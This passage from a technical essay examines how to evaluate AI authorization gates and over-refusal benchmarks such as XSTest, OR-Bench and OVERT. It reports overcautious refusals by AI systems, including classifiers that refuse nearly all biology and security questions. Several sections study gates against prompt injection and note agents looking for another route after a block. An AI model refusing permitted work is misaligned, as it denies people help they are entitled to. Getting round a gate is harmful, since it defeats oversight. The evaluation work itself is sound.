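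*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more graduated score for customer-service agents. An agent earns credit for refusing a manipulative customer in proportion to its success on matched legitimate tasks, so refusing everything earns nothing. But the pairs change the request as well as the permission. In one pair, the attacker wants a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address, and the honest customer wants it on a card already in the account. An agent could tell these requests apart without checking whether anyone had given the required approval.

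The opposite test keeps the permission fixed and changes something that shouldn't matter. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 constructed cases in which a user authorises an action, such as a payment to Alice. In one version of each case, the user supplies a necessary detail, such as Alice's account number, and in the other the agent gets the same detail from a legitimate tool. The paper tests a score, modelled on an existing defence against prompt injection, that compares how far the user's request and outside text each support an action. In all 24 cases, the score pointed more towards an attack when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. At a threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions, the score missed 75% of the unauthorised ones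 with one scoring model and 62.5% with another.

### Blocks that are not refusals

In AuthorizationPairs, an answer that the software can't read also stops the action. Anyone who counts only prevented harm will count that as a success. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B with two review formats. In "structured review", the model had to set out the policy's requirements, its findings and its evidence in JSON, a strict data format. "Schema review" used the same instructions but forced the output to follow the format. Neither let through any of the 80 forbidden requests:

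| | Structured review | Schema review |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests refused | 22 | 80 |
| Forbidden requests blocked by an unusable output | 58 | 0 |
| Legitimate requests approved | 10 | 71 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 3 | 9 |
| Legitimate requests blocked by an unusable output | 67 | 0 |

The wrongful approval rate is zero for both structured review and schema review. If every block counts as a refusal, the wrongful refusal rate is 87.5% for structured review and 11.3% for schema review. These rates don't show that JSON syntax errors caused almost all of the difference. Forcing the format removed those errors without using more tokens, but an owner who saw only the 87.5% might have spent weeks rewriting the policy.

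Unusable outputs should stay in the denominator. If an evaluator dropped them, structured review would have a wrongful refusal rate of 3 in 13, or 23%, even though the gate stopped seven of every eight legitimate requests.

Structured review's record of zero wrongful approvals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model refused only 22 forbidden requests. If those were a random sample of its judgements, the true wrongful approval rate could be as high as 13%. Mistakes hidden by the faulty format can take effect once someone repairs it. In three further runs with random sampling, schema review approved 6, 0 and 3 forbidden requests, while structured review approved 1, 1 and 2.

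A gate can also give a readable refusal for a bad reason. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents on simulated airline and retail customer service, in some conditions with a gate that checked changes to the database. In one retail run, the gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because the text it received did not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status began at character 950 of a record, but the software had passed only the first 800 characters to the gate. Im found this fault, which a count of unusable outputs would have missed, by reading the logs.

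Im's study also shows how a strict judge can look good when only the violations it catches are counted. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging finished conversations with access to the company's policy, caught all 11 forbidden database changes in a human-labelled sample. It also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged entirely correct. Without the policy, it caught 5 of the 11 and failed 11 of the 55. With the policy, it therefore failed about five more correct conversations for each additional forbidden change it caught.

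### When a second reviewer is worth adding

The two gates with perfect scores on the written scenarios, Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, performed differently on the second part of AuthorizationPairs. This part takes 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide access by formal rules. The systems' own engines label the requests, so the labels involve no human judgement. On the 1,215 test requests, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time and Safeguard 84.2%. For example, Safeguard refused to let an employee see an expense she had submitted, because it missed that the rules let submitters edit their expenses and let anyone who can edit an expense view it.

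That gap is a good reason not to rely on a perfect score on invented scenarios. The researchers drafted the scenarios with AI help, and all three labellers work in security, so doctors or lawyers might read some of the policies differently. The labellers also saw a scenario's four contexts side by side, which makes the relevant difference easier to notice than in a single real request. The tested gate receives the relevant policy and evidence with each request, while a gate in real use may have to find them. The formal requests are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

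The researchers used the formal requests to test combinations of reviewers in which every reviewer has to approve. Their order doesn't affect which requests get through. In the table, an unusable output counts as a refusal:

| Reviewers | Wrongful approvals (of 448) | Wrongful refusals (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 119 |
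| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 181 |
| All three | 0 | 265 |

Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B removes 260 wrongful approvals and adds 8 wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile unless a wrongful refusal is more than about 32 times as bad as a wrongful approval. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removes 1 wrongful approval and adds 171 wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is more than 171 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

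About 37% of these requests are forbidden, and the break-even ratios rise steeply if forbidden requests are rarer:

| Base rate | Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B | Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (the test) | 0.03 | 171 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 100,000 |

The right-hand column depends on a single wrongful approval, in which Qwen3.5-27B let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Even if the requests were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for a count of one would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 wrongful approvals. With the test's own mix of requests, the break-even ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 30 to well into the thousands.

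Qwen3.5-27B alone makes one wrongful approval, the same as the pair, and 109 fewer wrongful refusals, so the owner should replace the smaller model with it instead of using both. The first addition looks worthwhile only because it is compared with the smaller model alone, which is a poor reviewer. Within the pair, the smaller model helps only by screening out some requests before they reach the larger one, which saves about a quarter of the larger model's output tokens. An evaluator who reports the benefit of a second reviewer should therefore also report how that reviewer performs alone.

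### Requests that stop working when the total improves

A change to a gate can fix some requests and break others, but a total shows only the net difference. Moving Qwen3.5-9B from a bare decision to schema review raised the number of legitimate requests it completed from 60 to 71 out of 80. From those totals alone, the number of newly broken requests could be anything from 0 to 9. The change fixed 13 requests and broke 2, one of which was a 75-dollar refund by an employee authorised to refund up to 100 dollars.

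The researchers repeated the comparison in six runs, three with each Qwen model. Five runs had both gains and losses, and the net change ranged from 3 fewer completed requests to 27 more. One run with the larger model completed 74 requests under each format, but two of the 74 were different requests.

In research on model updates, a negative flip is an answer that was right before the update and wrong after it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that limit the rate of such flips. Predicting them is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined warning signs that take little compute, such as a model's confidence or how much its answer changed, and as its title indicates, none worked everywhere.

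A rate can rise while the number of correct results falls. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a revision to some testing software that raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, although the number of tests with a correct verdict dropped from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because it counted only tests with a decisive verdict, and the number of those dropped from 470 to 442. A rule that accuracy must not fall would have accepted the revision, which changed the outcome labels of 214 tests.

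Jing and colleagues propose an acceptance test for changes to a gate. To pass, the new version of the gate has to block a designated set of forbidden actions, return usable decisions and keep approving a named list of legitimate requests. The owner fixes the list in advance, and success on other requests can't make up for failing to approve one on the list. Each named request has a forbidden counterpart, so a new version can't pass by approving everything.

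This condition suits requests that people depend on, such as routine refunds or a nurse's access to records after a shift handover. Like any veto, it applies no matter how much a change improves other results. A change that stopped fifty forbidden payments would fail the test if it broke one refund on the list, so the list should be short. Requiring both of the other conditions can also be too strict. Of the 15 ways to order one, two or three of the reviewers above, none had both zero wrongful approvals and zero unusable outputs.

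Results also vary randomly between runs. With the bare-decision format, the same small model completed 57, 41 and 71 of the 80 legitimate requests in three runs, so a request that fails once after a change may have failed by chance. A gate that approves each of 20 named requests 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing to approve at least one in a single pass. The owner should run each named request several times on both versions and compare how often it succeeds.

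### What the agent does after a refusal

AuthorizationPairs ends each case at the gate's decision, but an agent usually carries on after a block. Auto mode and Auto-review are both designed for it to look for another route. Ahad and colleagues recorded what agents did after a block in a live test of AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection. When AttriGuard correctly blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to complete the authorised one in 12 of 13 cases. When it wrongly blocked an authorised action, the user lost the authorised result in all 9 cases. The numbers are small and come from 14 tasks, but they give reason not to assume that a wrongful refusal only makes the agent retry.

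How much harm a gate prevents also depends on what happens after a refusal. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied how much an owner can learn about a proposed gate from existing logs. They recorded 7,200 runs of a coding agent in a sandbox with every command allowed, while a second model scored each command for risk. They considered two gates that would refuse commands scored above a threshold and let the agent try again up to twice. Gate 2 had the lower threshold, so it refused more. The owner would approve a gate if at most 25% of runs broke the sandbox's rules and at least 37% completed their task.

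The simplest way to use the log is to assume that each run would have ended at its first refusal. The table compares this with two better methods:

| Method | Gate 1: runs with harm | Gate 1: decision | Gate 2: runs with harm | Gate 2: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a refusal as the end of the run | 24.45% | Approve | 10.0% | Reject |
| Rerun only the blocked runs | 27.9% | Reject | 15.8% | Approve |
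| Run the gates live | 28.8% | Reject | 16.5% | Approve |

Assuming that a refusal ends the run gives the wrong answer for both gates. It underestimates the harm from gate 1 because some agents broke the rules on a later attempt. It also leads to rejecting gate 2, because counting every stopped run as a failure puts task success at 33.4%, below the required 37%. In live runs, many agents recovered after a refusal, and task success was above 37%.

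Zhao and colleagues compared these decisions after seeing the results, and the comparison ignores uncertainty in the estimates. Their actual rule required 95% confidence that a gate met both limits, and an estimate of 24.45% is too close to 25% to pass. An evaluator following that rule would therefore not have approved gate 1 but would still have wrongly rejected gate 2.

The log contains no refusals, so no analysis of it could narrow the harm under gate 1 beyond a range of 24.4% to 34.5%. The exact figure depended on what the agent did after a refusal. The researchers had saved the state of the sandbox before high-risk commands, so they could restart each blocked run at the point of refusal. These restarts took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live. The method worked for cooperative agents that didn't know about the gate in advance. In another experiment, announcing a gate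 in the agent's instructions changed its behaviour, and the log no longer predicted the results.

### Weighting errors by severity

All the counts so far weight every wrongful approval equally, whether it opens a folder or moves money. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, weights them by severity. Before a task starts, Noyan's gate reads the description and decides which of 15 permissions the agent should have. Each unnecessary permission it grants adds 3, 2 or 1 points to its score, depending on the permission's risk.

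Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this job, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, averaged over permissions | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| Severity points of unnecessary permissions, per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |

The two models look equal on F1, but they make opposite mistakes. RoBERTa-large grants unnecessary permissions worth 0.49 fewer severity points per task, but the share of tasks in which it denies a needed permission is 10 percentage points higher. It is therefore the better gate only if denying a task a permission it needs is less bad than granting 4.9 points of unnecessary permissions, or about one and a half permissions from the riskiest class. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for security, but it failed the standard he had set in advance, which required that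 fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission.

Noyan's headline metric, "attack-surface elimination", is the severity-weighted share of all permissions that the system withholds, so withholding a permission that the task needed raises the score. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding fixed limits for each department raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, and the whole gain came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. Noyan acknowledges this and says the metric needs to be read together with the share of tasks denied a permission.

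The test used only 100 synthetic tasks, so Noyan considers the gap in F1 negligible. All the tasks were legitimate, and none of the descriptions was designed to trick the gate into granting too much. The results are therefore little evidence of how either model would perform against an attacker.

The weights are also open to dispute. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. Either of two permissions lets an agent read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One covers 286 operations and lets the agent change data, while the other covers 565 operations but is read-only. Which is riskier depends on whether the owner worries more about damage or exposure.

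Xu compared such pairs, where neither option is simply a smaller version of the other, on four measures of risk: the number of operations, the number that change data, the number of services reached and the administrative powers included. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, at least two measures ranked the options in opposite orders. These conflicts matter less for Google than that figure suggests, because only 3.2% of the Google tasks built from Google's own groupings of operations had more than one minimal option. For Microsoft's main business service, the share of tasks with more than one was about 30%. An evaluator who ranks gates by a severity-weighted score should therefore publish the weights and check whether a different plausible set would change the ranking.

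## Over-refusal tests for language models

When a chatbot declines a question, the model that decides to refuse is often the same one that would have written the answer. An evaluator can test such a model with harmful prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, and report the share it refuses. This share is 1 minus the wrongful approval rate, and more caution can never lower it. A model that refused every prompt would score 100%, but as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest*, it would be completely useless as well as perfectly harmless.

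Developers face the same problem in training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward a model for answering harmful prompts safely. They also include harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, because the model could otherwise end up refusing everything.

### XSTest

Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that a model is likely to refuse, and measure how often it does. XSTest has 250 clearly safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with a second, dangerous meaning, another asks about violence in video games, and another asks for the private details of fictional characters. A model that answered everything would score perfectly on these prompts, so XSTest also has 200 unsafe ones, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a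 person".

Röttger's team read the responses and sorted them into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. On the safe prompts, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original safety instructions | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without them | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
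| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Without safety instructions, Mistral 7B had the lowest refusal rates here, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and had the best combination of the two error rates.

GPT-4's 6.4% rate represents 16 full refusals, 13 of them in the group of questions about fictional characters, such as one asking for James Bond's social security number. Without that group, its rate would have been 1.3%. The average depends on which prompt types the test's designers included, and they didn't choose these ten to match what users ask.

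### OR-Bench and its hard subset

XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted that models such as Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe prompts. Their benchmark, OR-Bench, which appeared at ICML in 2025, uses language models to write prompts in bulk.

OR-Bench began with 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm, written by Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions. After duplicates were removed, Mixtral rewrote each prompt as five that should be harmless but still sound dangerous. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they voted that a prompt was unsafe, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt was kept if the three models considered the answer safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful ones to catch models that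 answer everything.

Newer models refused few of the 80,000 prompts, so Cui and colleagues made a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected. They detected refusals on the full set by searching for stock phrases, and on the hard and harmful sets by using GPT-4 to classify responses. On samples from two models, the two methods differed by 2.4% and 1.2%.

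Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. Across 32 models, the Spearman correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Many apparent improvements were therefore just changes of operating point. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts and the January 2024 version only 13%, but the later version also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

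Making a model more cautious can also make it refuse more harmless prompts, and the size of this trade-off can differ between models. In one experiment, telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe raised its refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on harmless prompts therefore rose by about 1.6 points for each point on harmful prompts, compared with about half a point for Mistral Large.

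Refusal rates on the hard subset exaggerate how often a model refuses in ordinary use. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard prompts and 73% of the full set, and even the full set contains only prompts designed to provoke refusals. Cui and colleagues warn that selecting the hard prompts amplifies the results. The selection is also unfair to the models whose refusals determined which prompts to include.

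The selection may also concentrate labelling errors. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful if 10% were harmful beforehand, and they think the true figure before the vote was lower. But 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so selecting prompts that several models refused tends to favour the mislabelled ones. Some of the "over-refusals" on the hard subset may therefore be correct refusals.

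### Image models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built a similar benchmark for models that draw pictures from text. It has 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. A refusal here is easier to recognise than in text, because the model either produces no image or returns a blacked-out one. On harmful prompts, the researchers also had three other models vote on whether the image was actually harmful, since a model can accept a harmful prompt and still draw something innocuous. The table uses a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts:

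| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that led to a harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 17.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through the developer interface | 18.5% | 32.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 42.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 37.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 80.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal and call the trade-off fundamental. But they seem to have calculated it by treating each model's results in each broad category as a separate point. The correlation for the five averages in the table is 0.7. DALL-E 3, when used through the developer interface, has lower rates of both errors than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro, so an owner choosing among the three would face no trade-off on average.

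The two versions of DALL-E 3 differ by a trade-off between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT applies stricter filters. Its version's refusal rate on harmless prompts is 33.2 percentage points higher, and it produces harmful images in response to harmful prompts at a rate 15.1 points lower. If 1% of such requests were harmful, the ChatGPT version would be better only if a wrongful approval was more than about 220 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

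In the "illegal activities" category, two systems refused harmless prompts more often than their harmful counterparts. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT refused 74% and 67%. Simple caution wouldn't explain this pattern, and moving the refusal threshold can't fix a system that ranks requests in the wrong order. One refused harmless prompt asked for a video game scene about heroin smuggling, while its accepted harmful counterpart asked for a realistic picture of smugglers planning their routes.

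### What counts as a refusal

Text models can refuse politely, refuse and then answer, or change the subject. Many evaluators look for phrases like "I cannot", which is fast and cheap, but the errors differ between models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares phrase matching with a judge that assesses the whole response:

| Model | Refusals by phrase matching | Refusals by judge |
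|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

Phrase matching overcounts refusals by GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway, and undercounts refusals by Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone that isn't on the list of phrases. GPT-5 mini appears nearly five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5 under phrase matching, but less than twice as likely when the judge classifies the responses.

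A classifier built to spot harmful text will miss over-refusals. If a model refuses to explain how to kill weeds, for example, the classifier will label the refusal "safe" because it contains nothing harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore uses a safety classifier for harmful prompts and phrase matching for harmless ones. This is reasonable, but it measures the two error rates with different instruments, which have different biases.

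A refusal may come from a part of the system other than the model. A provider can run a classifier that stops the request before the model finishes answering, and a filter that removes the answer afterwards. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a classifier blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so a user experiences a combined refusal rate of 23.6%. Retraining the model would address only its own refusals, which are about a quarter of the total.

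### Partial answers

A model asked how a dangerous infection spreads can explain the general biology, leave out laboratory details and suggest where to find professional advice. The table of four outcomes has no cell for this response, because it grants part of the request and withholds the rest, which is partly right and partly wrong whether the request was legitimate or forbidden.

Evaluators who want two error rates have to count partial refusals as either answers or refusals. Llama 2's wrongful refusal rate on XSTest is 38% if they count as answers and 59.6% if they count as refusals. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that refusal is a "false binary".

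Decision theory can handle a third response if we give it its own costs. Let a partial answer lose a share $u$ of the value of answering a legitimate request, and do a share $v$ of the harm of approving a forbidden one. Its expected cost is then

$$p\,vA + (1-p)\,uR$$

where $p$, $A$ and $R$ are again the probability that the request is forbidden and the costs of the two errors. This is lower than the cost of both a full answer and a refusal when

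$$\frac{u}{1-v} \;<\; \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{A}{R} \;<\; \frac{1-u}{v}$$

Such a band exists only if $u + v < 1$. With $A = 100R$, a partial answer that loses 30% of the value and does 5% of the harm is the best response for any probability between about 0.3% and 12%. Without that option, the model should refuse any request with a probability above 1%. Like escalation, partial answers suit requests that are too risky to approve outright but too likely to be legitimate to refuse.

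In 2025, OpenAI proposed training models towards "safe completion", meaning the most helpful response that stays within safety limits. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this for health questions in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They collected 2,306 harmful health prompts from existing datasets, used the model Kimi-K2 to rewrite them into 39,886 milder ones, and kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven safety classifiers classified as harmless. Their hard subset has about 1,000 prompts that at least ten of the 30 tested models refused.

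Refusals were measured by phrase matching. Separately, Grok-4 sorted responses into four classes: no value, safety education, partial answer and full answer. The safe completion rate is the share of responses in the last two classes.

The second measure shows which models rarely refuse but also rarely help. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 6.9% of the hard prompts, one of the lowest rates in the study. But its safe completion rate was below 10%, so at least 83% of its responses were neither refusals nor useful answers. Qwen-Max refused 0.1% and gave a partial or full answer to about 70%. An evaluator who looked only at refusals would have rated the two models similarly.

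Zhang and colleagues also put GPT-5 among the models with high safe completion, although phrase matching counted 66.8% of its responses as refusals. If no response could count as both a refusal and a safe completion, its safe completion rate could not exceed 33.2%. Some responses probably count as both, because a model may say what it won't do and then offer general guidance.

Zhang and colleagues define safe completion as acknowledging the risks and giving substantive, accurate information, but their formula counts every partial or full answer, whether or not it meets that definition. A model that answered everything in full would therefore get a perfect score. They call Qwen-Max the best performer on this measure, although it refuses fewer harmful prompts than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models.

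The labels are also doubtful. When Grok-4 classified the hard prompts by intent, it labelled some malicious, although the benchmark treats them all as harmless. Fifteen models refused a prompt about how to present the colours in images of a skin lesion so that they support an "illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like a request to make a false account of a mole look convincing. A model could well be right to refuse this, but the benchmark counts the refusal as an error.

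### Ageing benchmarks

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tests whether rankings from established benchmarks hold up on new prompts. The researchers generated harmful prompts from records of real AI incidents and harmless ones from Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics, then selected prompts on which models tended to disagree. Human annotators who checked 200 harmless prompts almost always confirmed the labels.

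Refusing the new harmful prompts and refusing the new harmless ones had a Spearman correlation of 0.836 across models. Recalculating it from the published scores of all 24 models gives about 0.77, so the higher figure may cover only some of them. Either way, the two tendencies go together. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
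|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.7% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 44.5% | 0.0% |

A strong correlation shows that models differ a lot in caution, but the table shows that some also distinguish the two kinds of prompt better than others. GPT-OSS-120B has lower rates of both errors than Claude 3.5, and Claude 4.5 has lower rates of both than GPT-4o. The table therefore doesn't support Deniz and colleagues' stronger conclusion that current training can't separate the two kinds of prompt.

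The researchers then compared the ranking on the new harmless prompts with the rankings from four older over-refusal tests. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.596 for OR-Bench and −0.163 for XSTest. The XSTest result had a p-value of 0.327, so it shows no clear relationship between the two rankings.

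One likely reason is that modern models refuse so few XSTest prompts that chance determines much of their ranking. If one model refuses 1% of such prompts on average and another 2%, there is a 23% chance that the first will refuse at least as many as the second on a set of 250, where the expected counts are only 2.5 and 5. XSTest may also measure a different kind of over-refusal. It mostly detects models that react to single words, and a model that no longer does this can still refuse a serious question about discrimination. Models refused 16.3% of the new prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

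An old over-refusal test can still identify a model that over-refuses as crudely as Llama 2 did. A near-perfect score is weak evidence that a model handles today's borderline requests well, and weaker still if its developer trained on the published prompts. To compare good models, an evaluator needs new prompts with freshly checked labels, and enough of them to detect a difference of a percentage point or two. New prompts make comparisons over time harder, because a change in the refusal rate could come from the prompts rather than the models. The evaluator can separate the two effects by running the old and new models on both sets of prompts.

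Researchers still use the older tests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the average refusal rate over 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Each benchmark counts for half of the average, so a prompt from XSTest, the test that agreed worst with new data, has about 4.5 times the weight of an OR-Bench prompt.

### How the mix of prompts sets the cost ratio

Some evaluators combine results on harmful and harmless prompts into one score. Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) trained models on different styles of refusal. The models refused fewer harmless prompts when the training examples explained the problem without first saying "I cannot help with that". Their single score is F1, with compliance as the positive class. Judging by the reported precision and recall, the test had about 550 harmless prompts and 620 harmful ones.

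The table shows F1 for two versions of Mistral 7B from this study, recalculated for other mixes of harmful and harmless prompts with the error rates unchanged. The cautious version was trained on refusals followed by a reason. It wrongly approved about 0.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly refused 48% of harmless ones. The permissive version was trained on reasons that named the specific request, and its rates were about 6.3% and 16%.

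| Share of prompts that are harmful | Cautious version | Permissive version | Answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 53% (the test) | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The same models appear in every row, but a different one scores highest in each. Even on the test's own mix of prompts, answering everything scores 0.64, while a Llama model trained on the usual style of refusal scores 0.56, even though it answered only 2% of the harmful prompts.

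For accuracy over a pooled set of prompts, the effect of the mix is easy to calculate. Suppose that a test has $H$ harmful prompts and $L$ harmless ones. A model then makes $Ha + Lr$ errors, where $a$ and $r$ are again its wrongful approval and wrongful refusal rates. At a base rate $b$ in use, counting errors ranks all models in the same order as expected cost only if

$$\frac{A}{R} = \frac{H}{L}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}$$

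An evaluator who pools the prompts and picks the most accurate model is therefore assuming this cost ratio. With a base rate of 1% in use, the benchmarks described above would imply:

| Prompts pooled | Harmful | Harmless | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | 79 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 600 | 1,000 | 59 |
| OR-Bench, full set | 600 | 80,000 | 0.7 |
| OVERT, sample | 1,785 | 1,800 | 98 |
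| OVERT, full set | 1,785 | 4,600 | 38 |

Using OR-Bench's hard subset implies that a wrongful approval is 59 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, while using the full set implies that it is slightly less bad. The designers chose the numbers of prompts for other reasons, such as how many they could generate. For F1 with compliance as the positive class, the implied ratio also depends on the model's score, as it did for the gates compared earlier. On Kim and Kim's test, the ratio is about 88 for a model that scores 0.88.

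Averages of several benchmarks have the same problem. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages XSTest with three tests of harmful prompts and one of social bias. If all five count equally, a one-point rise in wrongful approvals on all three harmful sets lowers a model's average three times as much as a one-point rise in wrongful refusals on XSTest. If 1% of requests are harmful, this weighting treats one wrongful approval as being as bad as 297 wrongful refusals. The average also doesn't show which error a model makes. Deniz and colleagues tested models on their new harmful prompts and found that safer models tended to have lower XSTest scores on this leaderboard.

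An evaluator can avoid these problems by reporting the two error rates separately, or by combining them using a stated base rate and a stated ratio of the harm each error causes. But the second option requires the wrongful refusal rate for ordinary requests, which deliberately provocative prompts cannot measure.

### Curated prompts and ordinary traffic

Refusal rates on hard prompts and ordinary questions can differ enormously. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 60.3% of the hard prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench, but only 0.03% (one response in 3,600) in *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages. HealMed uses a stricter definition, counting only explicit refusals that give no useful information, but this can't explain a difference of that size. Evaluators can use hard prompts to find where a model goes wrong and ordinary questions to measure how often that affects anyone.

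The average can also hide a problem for particular users. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the medical questions overall, but none in English and 2% in Zulu.

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" monitor conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, described in 2025, increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The second version had a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, which is correct if both figures are percentages of queries.

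These figures may not measure the same thing. The first is an increase over the model's refusals without classifiers, while Anthropic describes the second as a rate. They are comparable if the second counts only blocks by the classifiers, not the model's own refusals. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes the 0.05% differently, as the refusal rate "on production traffic". A rate over all traffic includes correct refusals. For example, if 5,000 of 10 million queries were refused and 1,800 of those refusals were correct, the wrongful refusal rate would be about 0.03%.

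The overall refusal rate is therefore close to an upper limit on the wrongful refusal rate if forbidden queries are rare. This makes it useful without anyone having to label millions of conversations. Like OpenAI's approval rates for Auto-review, it gives no information about wrongful approvals.

An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how the system treats the people it is most likely to block. Most users never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. Suppose that 1 query in 1,000 is a legitimate question on a subject close to those the classifiers block, and that the system wrongly refuses only questions of this kind. An overall wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that the system refused half of them.

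### Blocked biology and security questions

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which adds classifiers to the same underlying model as Mythos 5, initially available only to selected partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities and building advanced AI. Flagged requests can go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

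*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Claude Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another independent tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results show that the system blocks legitimate requests, but because they come from test questions, they don't measure how often it denies working scientists and security staff answers they need.

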